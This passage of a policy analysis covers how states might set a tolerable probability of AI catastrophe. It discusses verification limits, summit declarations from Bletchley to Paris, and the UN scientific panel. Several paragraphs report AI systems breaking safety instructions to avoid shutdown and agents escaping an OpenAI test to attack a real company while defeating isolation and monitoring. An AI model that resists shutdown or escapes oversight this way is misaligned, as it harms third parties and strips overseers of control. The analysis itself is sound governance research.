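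Some inputs will be secret. An estimate of how many groups want a biological weapon may come from spies, and a detailed scenario could serve as instructions for an attacker. Jackson and colleagues' participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the general findings and trusted technical bodies see the details. They thought a risk model's structure was often more useful to share than its values. States could agree on the structure and let each government insert its own secret values, but then nobody else could check them. For accidents and near misses, participants pointed to an American scheme in which airlines and crews report to NASA, because companies were reluctant to give such information directly to their regulator.

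### The objection that nobody can verify the probability

Critics of a probability ceiling can accept everything above and still object that no one can check the final number. As with self-replication, testers need about 3 million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a given kind of failure is rarer than 1 in a million. This figure comes from the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials, (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of failure in each. A single failure would increase the number of trials needed, and developers replace their systems long before anyone could collect that much evidence from serious attacks.

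Each year of history counts as one trial for estimating the risk of a catastrophe, so showing by experience alone that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without one. The risk of extinction is even harder to estimate this way, because any record people can consult is one in which extinction did not happen.

Engineers usually avoid this problem by testing parts separately. If a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails independently less than once in 100 trials, the combined risk is below 1 in a million, and about 900 trials would be enough to show it. But if one jailbreak disables all three safeguards once in 1,000 trials, the true risk is at least a thousand times higher than the calculated risk. Showing that such a shared failure occurs less than once in a million trials would take the same 3 million trials that testing parts was meant to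 avoid.

Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues concede that AI risk models lack such a check, and that waiting for the outcomes needed to make one would defeat the models' purpose. They also warn that when data are sparse, a small change in assumptions can greatly change the result. A government could therefore get the answer it wants by adjusting a few inputs within their plausible ranges, and only a disaster would prove that answer wrong.

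Well-informed people disagree enough about the risk to affect whether a ceiling would be met. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Spread evenly over 78 years, these figures are about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 a year. If the ceiling were 1 in 10,000 a year, the superforecasters' estimate would be below it and the specialists' would be almost four times the limit. The groups' estimates moved little closer after months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments. These forecasts predate ChatGPT and both groups may have changed their minds since, but no observation has settled which was closer to the truth.

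This objection is strong enough to defeat any treaty that requires proof that extinction risk is below a tiny figure. It is weaker against a treaty that uses estimates as one input to a decision. It also applies to people who oppose a ceiling because they think the risk is negligible, since they can't verify that either.

### Conservative bounds

The two groups would disagree about whether the risk exceeds a ceiling only if that ceiling lies between their estimates. Both estimates are below a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 a year and above Russell's ceiling of 1 in 100 million, which even the superforecasters' figure exceeds by a factor of thousands. States could therefore act together on some ceilings without deciding which group is right.

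When the ceiling falls within the range of risk estimates, states could compare it with the upper end of the range instead of the middle. The EU code requires a margin for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave out such a margin.

States would need to define "the upper end", perhaps as the figure that 90% of a panel's estimates fall below. Otherwise, the person with the highest estimate would set it. States would also need to allow for scenarios that nobody had modelled, perhaps by reserving half of the ceiling for them. Nobody can calculate the right reserve, and caution has drawbacks here, as it does with radiation.

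### Agreed procedures instead of agreed beliefs

States can act on a shared probability estimate without all believing it. They could agree beforehand on the scenarios, the panel and the rule for combining its answers, then treat the result as binding, much as the losing side in a lawsuit obeys a judgment it considers wrong. Governments already treat the disputed estimate of harm from small radiation doses similarly. An outsider can check from a panel's records whether it followed its procedure, though not whether the resulting probability is correct.

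Following a procedure correctly doesn't guarantee a good estimate, so states would want to test as much of the procedure as they could. Researchers can run experiments with volunteers to check whether AI helps novices as much as a panel predicted. Modellers can apply their method to ordinary cybercrime and compare the results with actual losses, although sources differ widely on how large those losses are. They can also vary each input to see whether the conclusion changes. A method that estimated ransomware losses badly would deserve little trust on pandemics, but passing these checks would not validate its final figure for a catastrophe.

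Jackson and colleagues recommend using several risk models built on different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If American, Chinese and European teams worked separately and reached similar figures, each government would have more reason to accept them. If their figures differed, the teams might still agree on which safeguard reduces the risk most, and states could require that one first. But models built from the same tests and the same few experts could produce similar figures because they share the same mistakes.

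Some body would have to combine the results, and the UN's scientific panel on AI might take on that role. Workshop participants liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but noted that its need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. Governments with leading AI companies would have the same preference, and could act on it by bargaining over the shared procedure before the first estimate is made or by nominating only optimists.

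### The burden of proof

The Beijing scientists would block a release whenever the evidence is inconclusive, and the same rule could settle disputes over estimates. If plausible estimates of a new system's risk run from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year and the ceiling is 1 in 10,000, the developer could not release it until it had shown that the risk was below the ceiling. This burden of proof also gives the developer, which has the most money and knows the system best, a reason to pay for better evidence.

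A developer would naturally choose the assumptions that suit it. Some of Jackson and colleagues' participants therefore wanted developers to produce the basic risk model and independent evaluators to challenge it using their own information. The same organisation should not advise a developer and later audit it. Ziosi and colleagues find that in many early audits called external, the developer chose and paid the auditor, and could sometimes block publication of bad results.

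This reply is the most persuasive of the three for systems that could do irreversible harm, but it doesn't make the probability easier to verify, so a very low ceiling such as Russell's would still amount to a ban. States that want a ceiling rather than a ban would have to write down what evidence is enough: which scenarios the developer must cover, which tests it must pass, how large a margin it must leave and who may reject its case. They could check whether developers met those requirements, but would have to accept that the probability of catastrophe remains a judgement.

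## What groups of states have declared since 2023

No group of states has yet committed to a shared limit on frontier AI risk. The closest attempt was in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers there planned to identify thresholds of severe risk and hoped to have proposals ready for a summit in Paris less than nine months later, but the Paris summit adopted none. States have issued six main joint texts since 2023, none of them legally binding.

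| Text | Who signed | What it contains on a shared limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Nothing; each country makes its own policies |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | A plan to identify thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Nothing |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Dozens of countries and organisations | Nothing |
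| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | A request to explore an institution that would respond to capability thresholds |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 countries, with 9 companies | Nothing; national authorities choose the safety standards |

### From Bletchley to Seoul

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and both the United States and China signed its declaration. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. They also accepted that each country would develop its own policies and that these might differ, so each government remained free to decide how much risk to tolerate.

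Thresholds entered the discussion six months later, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI would be severe without appropriate safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

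This wording commits the ministers to very little. They stated a plan and an ambition to produce proposals for consideration, without committing to put any thresholds in force. They also did not say that the thresholds would be the same everywhere. Elsewhere, the statement recognises a role for governments in managing frontier AI within their "respective jurisdictions", so 27 different national thresholds would also have fitted the text.

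The British government, which co-hosted the summit, made the agreement sound firmer than the ministers' statement did. Its press release of the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", although the ministers had not called the thresholds shared. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, added that countries would collaborate to "set" thresholds, while the ministers had written only of identifying them. The press release's opening line is closer to the statement, because it refers only to "developing proposals for assessing AI risks". Someone who read only the line about shared thresholds would think that states had agreed in 2024 to have a common limit, when they had agreed to look for thresholds.

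Chinese officials joined the discussions in Seoul on the day of the statement, but China did not sign it. The group that planned to identify thresholds therefore lacked one of the two countries where companies build the most capable models.

### What a Seoul threshold would have measured

The ministers were looking for the point at which a model would be dangerous without safeguards. Even if they had succeeded, they would not have set a tolerable level of risk, because that also has to cover the danger that remains once safeguards are in place.

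Suppose a new model without safeguards would add 1 in 1,000 a year to the chance of an engineered pandemic, and its developer's safeguards would remove nine-tenths of that risk. Ministers might agree that 1 in 1,000 is severe, but they would still have to decide whether the remaining 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. The Seoul plan called for capability thresholds but not for a maximum tolerable probability of harm.

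The ministers named two kinds of AI capability that could pose severe risks. One is giving meaningful assistance to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons. The other is evading human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or replicating without permission. "Meaningful" is vague, and Jackson and colleagues criticise its use in tests for biological weapons. The ministers did not list cyberattacks, although companies were already setting thresholds for them.

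The ministers also suggested that an assessor might consider a model's abilities and tendencies, its safeguards, how well these resist attack, how people might misuse the model and how many people it reaches. The list sensibly includes several things that a capability test misses. But the ministers gave no method for combining the items, so two governments could consider all of them and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

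### The thresholds that companies set for themselves

The day before the ministers issued their statement, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, with thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the remaining risk below those thresholds.

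On paper, the companies promised more than the ministers did. Their promise covered the risk left after safeguards and specified what a company must do if that risk is too high. But each company chose its own thresholds and could express them as capabilities, as estimates of risk or in other ways.

The Commitments were meant to connect these private thresholds to public ones. Companies agreed to consult trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, and to align their thresholds with any relevant international agreements those governments had joined. But no agreement contained a threshold for frontier AI, and the governments planned to work out their own thresholds with the companies, so each side was partly waiting for the other.

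*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from every framework would have scored only 52%. Almost none had stated a numerical risk tolerance or specified a capability at which they would pause development. One framework, for example, scored 10% on the criterion of expressing its risk tolerance as a probability.

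These scores depend on the evaluators' criteria, and a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, since the Commitments never required companies to state a probability. The missing pause points are harder to excuse because the companies had agreed that some risks would require them to stop. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has passed its pause point if it has not said where that point is.

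The frameworks were also a poor basis for a common limit because companies set different rules, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did on cyberattacks. Ministers who wanted to base an international threshold on the companies' own would first have had to choose between them.

### Paris and New Delhi

The proposals were due before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Its closing statement praised the meetings at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but it included no thresholds and no new date for proposing any. China and India signed the statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

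Britain's government refused to sign the Paris statement, saying that it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The refusal is therefore not evidence that Britain had turned against international rules. Still, the previous government had announced "shared risk thresholds" in May 2024, and its successor left Paris without any.

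The New Delhi summit of February 2026 did not revive the Seoul plan. Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, an opinion article, dismisses the New Delhi Declaration as "empty language" that countries can sign without changing anything. Companies at the summit made broad promises, again voluntary, to study AI's impact, which is a much smaller undertaking than stopping at a threshold.

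The article also describes how the summits' names changed, from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi. The names fit the shift in subject, but they are weak evidence about what governments will accept, because the Seoul summit had already dropped "Safety" from its title and still produced the series' only plan for thresholds.

### Why Seoul produced no common figure

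The AI Seoul Summit statement partly explains the lack of an agreed figure. The ministers did not ask for one, so no one broke a promise by not producing it. They also did not assign anyone to draft the thresholds or say whether these should be test scores, probabilities or descriptions in words. The only deadline they set was for proposals.

The ministers also admitted that they needed more empirical data on certain risks. A survey that Schuett and colleagues carried out that autumn supports this view, as it recorded doubts about current risk estimates.

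Poor data can explain why states did not agree on a probability, but not why they agreed on no threshold at all, because a threshold stated in words needs much less evidence. CFG had urged governments to adopt interim thresholds of this kind, but the Paris statement included none.

Other explanations are inferred from what governments did. The American government changed on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, and the new one has since rejected global control of AI. The change probably ended any chance of an agreement in Paris that included the United States. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the government that signed in Seoul was in office for eight of the months when officials were supposed to be preparing proposals.

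The companies' promises may also have reduced the pressure on ministers, who could answer questions about dangerous models by pointing to the frameworks that companies were about to publish. China's absence may have mattered too, since a strict threshold among the Seoul signatories would have restrained American companies and left the Chinese government free to set a looser one. The declarations do not show whether either factor influenced a decision.

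The best-supported explanation is that nobody was responsible for the work. In aviation and radiation protection, standing bodies drafted the numbers and kept revising them, while the Seoul ministers relied on officials from 27 countries to organise themselves between summits. Even a drafting body might not have been enough. The IAEA's advisers had target figures for reactor accidents by 1999, but states have never written them into the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

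### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

States returned to thresholds after the breaches of July 2026. On 21 September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal that other leaders had agreed to sign. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
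2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region obtain scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The leaders addressed their request for mandatory testing to companies, although most of the leaders head governments that could propose laws requiring it. A company can later remove a testing rule that it wrote into its own protocol.

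The leaders proposed that states meet if a threshold is crossed. No earlier joint declaration had proposed any international consequence for crossing one. The leaders did not say who would choose the thresholds, whether a developer would have to wait for the meeting before releasing its model, or what states could require after they met.

If the institution had existed in April 2026 and used the lowest line of the cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues drafted, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview would both have triggered a meeting that month. If the institution had learned the results only after release, ministers would have been discussing models that customers were already using. If it had learned them beforehand but had no power to delay the release, the developer could still have released its model while ministers were arranging to meet.

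A duty to meet still has advantages over a limit. Governments could agree to it without settling in advance what they would do about a dangerous model. They would also have to define at least one common threshold for it to work, which would be more than the Seoul plan achieved. However, governments might treat the meetings as a substitute for a limit, particularly if the first few ended without a decision.

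According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors can check nuclear material because states have accepted inspections in binding agreements, whereas the Call asks states only to explore creating an institution. The IAEA is also not a precedent for a binding probability ceiling, since its safety standards are voluntary for most users.

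### Who signed the Call

The published list of 21 September has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. On 22 September, CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* also reported 22 leaders, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, probably by counting Finland twice. The list remained open to new signatories, so these figures may be out of date.

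The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc counted. China nevertheless accepts international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

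Only nine of the 27 countries that signed in Seoul were on the September list, so the Call cannot be read as the Seoul group renewing its plan. Some of the other countries may agree with the Call and have stayed away for diplomatic reasons. Most of the signatories have no company developing frontier AI, which makes the Call easier for them to support. They still have some influence over foreign developers, because a company that wants customers in Germany or Canada has to obey the laws there.

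Singapore, one of the signatories, went further. On 27 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. A framework convention usually sets general duties first and leaves detailed limits to later agreements, as the UN's climate convention did.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, on 9 November 2026. The Élysée published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government calls it a declaration. The full version on Government.nl has no capability threshold, red line or maximum probability. The signatories say they are building on work that includes the September Call and the companies' Seoul commitments, but they don't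 mention the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds.

They agreed to ensure strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This leaves each country to decide how much risk is tolerable, much as the Bletchley Declaration did. Two authorities could both require strict compliance while one tolerated a hundred times as much risk as the other.

Some of the other promises would help states that later wanted a common limit. The signatories intend to develop common technical standards and to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository. They also see value in classifying incidents the same way and sharing warning signs of serious harm. An international panel would need information like this to compare models from different countries. The signatories point to the network of national AI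 safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, for the technical work.

The list of dangers adds cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons to the chemical and biological weapons listed in Seoul, and it explicitly includes loss of control.

Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The July breaches happened during tests, a stage that this promise covers but a rule about release could miss. But the developers did not say what level of risk would oblige them to use the mechanisms. They also cannot shut down copies of a model whose weights other people have downloaded. They acknowledged the danger of people removing a model's safeguards and the importance of addressing it without losing the benefits of open models.

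Governments also recognised that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Liability could encourage a company to reduce its risk without anyone agreeing on a tolerable level of risk. It works badly for the worst cases, because a company cannot pay for damage that far exceeds its worth, and after extinction there would be nobody to compensate.

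Accounts of who signed differ here too. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies on 10 November. Her list lacks Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but includes a Japanese company, Sakana AI, that the Dutch list omits. The Dutch list is probably more reliable on countries, because it comes from a government that signed and because Canadian reporting also included Japan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. Google and Meta did not, and neither did the United States, although Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

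Only Canada and the Netherlands signed all three of the Seoul statement, the September Call and the November declaration. The European Commission, which signed the Call and represented the EU in Seoul, is not on the Dutch list of signatories to the November declaration. So far, the governments that want international control of frontier AI have not formed a stable group that could negotiate a limit.

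CeSIA, the French safety group that helps run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, complained that the November text lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, made a similar criticism in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. He did not object to the contents but thought they would never work without regulators to follow them up. The Seoul plan had a deadline but nobody responsible for its thresholds, and it produced none, which supports his view. The November declaration sets no date for completing its common framework.

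## The UN scientific panel as a basis for negotiation

The Seoul ministers did not make anyone responsible for their thresholds. The United Nations has since created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a standing body that could do part of that work. The panel assesses the evidence, and governments discuss its report at an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Any binding rules would have to come from later negotiations. The panel and the Dialogue began work in 2026, but as of 4 December states had not opened negotiations on a limit.

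### What the panel and the Dialogue may do

The General Assembly set up both bodies in August 2025 through resolution A/RES/79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution gives the panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must produce one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs when they see a need. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may tell governments how likely a harm is, or how much a safeguard would reduce the risk, but not how much risk to accept.

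The resolution also restricts the panel to non-military AI. The panel has taken this to exclude the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military. It can study a terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen, but not a government weapons programme that does the same, so any estimate it produced of total risk would be incomplete.

The panel's task is to synthesise and analyse "existing research", and the resolution gives it no explicit authority to test models or run its own expert elicitation. The panel could combine risk estimates from national teams, but those teams would have to produce them first.

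The Dialogue has even less power. It meets once a year for up to two days, and its co-chairs write a summary, which governments do not negotiate. Its list of subjects includes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI but not catastrophic risk or thresholds. Governments are due to come closer to bargaining in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must consult them to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for both bodies, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. States may also decide there whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

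### How states chose the members

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The secretary-general then held an open call, which drew more than 2,600 applicants from 140 countries (Shein, 2026, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*). He had to recommend 40 of them for their expertise, while balancing regions and sexes and considering governments' nominations. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and all had to disclose conflicts of interest.

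Agreement broke down over who should serve on the panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China in favour. The panel still includes two Americans, along with two Chinese members, two Germans and one member from each of 34 other countries, including Russia and Iran. The members elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

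### What the panel has found about catastrophe

In its preliminary report of 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems had already broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also found that AI is gradually reducing the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but it could not yet draw confident conclusions about the size of that risk.

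The report gives no probability of catastrophe and proposes no threshold. It notes that leading developers set their own risk thresholds and restrict models that exceed them, without standard tests or outside verification.

Poor evidence may explain why the panel gave no probability, but it did report uncertain economic forecasts. It cited a survey of economists, AI researchers and superforecasters whose median figure for AI's effect on American productivity was about 1.2% a year by 2030, or up to 2% if AI advances rapidly. There are also forecasts of extinction, including those from the 2022 tournament, and the panel could have reported them and the disagreement between forecasters without exceeding its mandate.

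Shein highlighted another conclusion, that nobody can currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is of little use to negotiators, because it would be equally true if the chance of such harm were 1 in 3 or 1 in a billion.

The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September, examined the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said three conditions that could lead to this had come together that summer in a real system rather than a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Better AI might not solve the problem, according to passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, because greater capability reduces random mistakes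 but makes a system with the wrong goal better at pursuing it.

The brief also found that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response all failed in the same incident. A risk model that treated these safeguards as independent would have given such an incident a probability near zero.

The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), gives no probability of losing control and no threshold for action. According to the release, the brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI will remain controllable. That is a fair reading of one incident. The panel's definition of loss of control could help states draft a red line, but they would have to agree on how often control may fail before it is no longer "reliable".

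### From Geneva to Bridgetown

At the launch of the preliminary report, Secretary-General António Guterres said the first Dialogue would "begin to turn science into shared action" (United Nations, 2026). The Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days after the panel published its findings, so governments had little time to study them. The report gave delegates a common starting point, but they did not set a threshold and had no authority to set one or to adopt the findings.

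Guterres later said that 111 of the countries at the meeting had never taken part in a discussion on AI, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. Many of these countries would depend on the panel in a negotiation, because most countries lack the expertise to assess a frontier model themselves.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned the Security Council about the risks of AI on 23 September, the Associated Press reported. The Council can consider military AI, which the panel cannot, and its decisions can bind every UN member. But the United States and China can each veto them. A briefing from two company heads is also a poor substitute for an independent assessment, since both sell the technology they were describing.

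Guterres made his own proposal on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown that the UN and Barbados hosted together. He asked states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to Noroeste, it would include:

- shared safety measures and common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
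- help for countries to put all this into practice

The list does not include a maximum level of risk. Guterres wanted comparable assessments and common terms, but not a single model for every country, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the summit did not aim to produce a treaty or binding rules. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the framework should help each country develop its own ways of assessing and managing risk.

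States could therefore do everything Guterres asked and still tolerate very different risks. Comparable assessments would at least make the differences visible. If two governments ran the same test on a model and only one allowed its release, the other would have to explain its decision.

The timing is awkward because Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, but he said he would urge his successor to give special attention to controlling AI. His one-year deadline falls during the Assembly session that will review the Global Digital Compact, so governments will already have a meeting where they can discuss the framework. In a video message to the summit, Emmanuel Macron suggested that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call before entering a market. He said 18 heads of state and government had signed the call, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks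 On Global AI Safety Framework*.

### Assessing a risk and deciding whether to tolerate it

Even a perfect estimate of AI risk would not settle how much risk states should tolerate. Suppose everyone accepts that a new model raises the annual chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. A government that expects the model to cure diseases and enrich its companies might accept this risk, while one that expects few of the benefits might refuse it without disputing the science. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained in Bridgetown that small states often have no chance to influence the rules that affect them. A global catastrophe would harm these states too, so they have a claim to a say in the limit even if they have no AI experts.

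The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) works under a similar restriction. It assesses what would happen at different levels of warming, but governments chose the targets in the Paris Agreement of 2015: to keep warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C. In 2021 the IPCC estimated how much more carbon dioxide the world could emit from the start of 2020 and still stay within 1.5°C:

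| Chance of staying within 1.5°C | Remaining emissions (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 500 |
| 67% | 400 |
| 83% | 300 |

The IPCC did not say which row to use, though the top and bottom rows differ by about five years of emissions at the rate of the time. The Paris Agreement doesn't specify the chance either, so governments set a temperature target without agreeing how sure they wanted to be of meeting it.

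The AI panel could offer a similar menu without exceeding its mandate. In this invented example, its 40 members each estimate the yearly risk of catastrophe from current systems:

| Possible ceiling | Members whose estimate is below it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 a year | 38 |
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 27 |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 14 |
| 1 in 1 million a year | 3 |

States would then choose a ceiling and decide how many panel members must think the systems meet it, without a recommendation from the panel on either choice. If a simple majority were enough, current systems would meet a ceiling of 1 in 1,000. If 36 members had to agree, the systems would meet only the ceiling of 1 in 100.

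The panel's 40 members include specialists in health, education and human rights, and most would have little basis for such an estimate. The resolution allows working groups, so a smaller group could review estimates by outside experts. Whoever chose the group's members would have some influence over the result.

Science and politics are also harder to separate than the menu implies. Before scientists can estimate the risk, someone has to choose which harms, baseline and scenarios to use, and these choices can determine whether a system meets a ceiling. States should make them openly before the panel starts work. Otherwise they will end up negotiating over how much risk to tolerate while appearing to argue about science.

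The climate comparison also has a practical weakness, because nobody can measure the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe the way they can check the world's temperature against the target. The IPCC gives its likelihood terms fixed meanings, such as a chance of at least 90% for "very likely". The AI panel's warning that the present gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" is not tied to such a scale, so two governments could endorse it while one took it to mean a 0.1% chance and the other 30%.

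### Whether the panel is too slow

An annual report is slow for this subject. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued, AI agents at the second Dialogue, in May 2027, would be able to complete tasks roughly three to six times as long as they could at the first. Part of the preliminary report was out of date within weeks. Its evidence that AI systems break safety instructions to avoid a shutdown came from laboratory tests, and OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and attacked a real company.

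Thematic briefs partly solve the problem of delay. The panel published its analysis of the breach about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, whereas the IPCC usually takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment. Two months is still too long to hold up every decision about a new model, but the panel need not make those decisions. It could update the evidence behind a capability threshold a few times a year, while national institutes tested individual models. The larger delay comes after the panel reports, because governments meet for at most two days a year and have given nobody the job of negotiating a threshold.

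### Whether the panel is politicized

States appointed the panel's members and can end its mandate at the coming review. The panel also relies partly on voluntary donations from governments, companies and foundations. Members who want the panel to survive therefore have some reason to avoid offending powerful states. The United States voted against appointing the members, so it could reject their findings, whatever they are.

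Critics could also object that Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, has campaigned for limits on AI by signing the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the UN panel cites for several of its findings on testing and control, so agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation. The panel also describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for talks between states, scientists and developers. It stops short of recommending one, but a government that wants to keep the UN out of AI will notice that the suggestion came from a UN panel.

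The main safeguard is that no government edits the findings. Members serve in a personal capacity, the UN secretariat does not direct their scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve their conclusions. Their range of nationalities also helps, because a finding that American, Chinese and Russian scientists all support is hard to dismiss as one country's propaganda. However, the preliminary report claims only "broad consensus", and members were not expected to endorse every point. If the panel estimated the probability of catastrophe, governments would learn more from the spread of members' estimates than from a statement most members could accept.

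Governments have much more control over the IPCC than over the AI panel. They approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which lets them weaken the wording but makes it harder for them to disown the result. The AI panel is more independent but has less commitment from governments. States could keep its scientific report independent and decide separately whether to use the report's estimates in a negotiation. A government that voted to use them would find it harder to dispute the evidence later, though it could still dispute the limit.

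### Whether the panel can get company data

Lack of access to company data is the most serious of these problems. The panel acknowledges in its preliminary report that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". The resolution gives the panel no power to demand anything.

The panel's brief on the breach combined and interpreted information that others had already made public. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had published the same counts in August, when OpenAI also released its own account. If a company concealed a similar breach, the panel would have nothing to analyse.

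Other scientific bodies also rely on research they did not carry out. The IPCC reviews published studies, and the ICRP set its radiation limits without running nuclear plants. But much of the climate evidence is public, while AI companies control access to their models and decide which internal tests to publish. Guterres has encouraged experts from frontier companies and national AI safety institutes to engage with the panel. This may help, but a company with worrying results could decline.

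Compulsory access would have to come from national laws or an international agreement, so states would need to negotiate what evidence developers must share before they could negotiate well about risk. They could start by requiring developers to report serious incidents and the results of specified tests to a national institute, which would pass a summary to the panel without details an attacker could use. This would require much less of governments than a limit on risk would. If a developer refused, the panel could publish a wider range of possible risk for its systems. If states then judged those systems by the upper end of the range, withholding data would put the developer at a disadvantage.

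## Risk limits in draft treaties

Researchers have drafted several treaties on frontier AI, but none states a maximum probability of catastrophe. Some call for a halt when the risk is "unacceptable" and leave a council or experts to decide when that is. The most detailed draft limits the computation used in training, which inspectors can check, but its drafters had to guess how much computation is safe. States that agreed to a halt would need a rule for ending it, and that rule would show how much risk they were prepared to tolerate.

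### What the drafts would require

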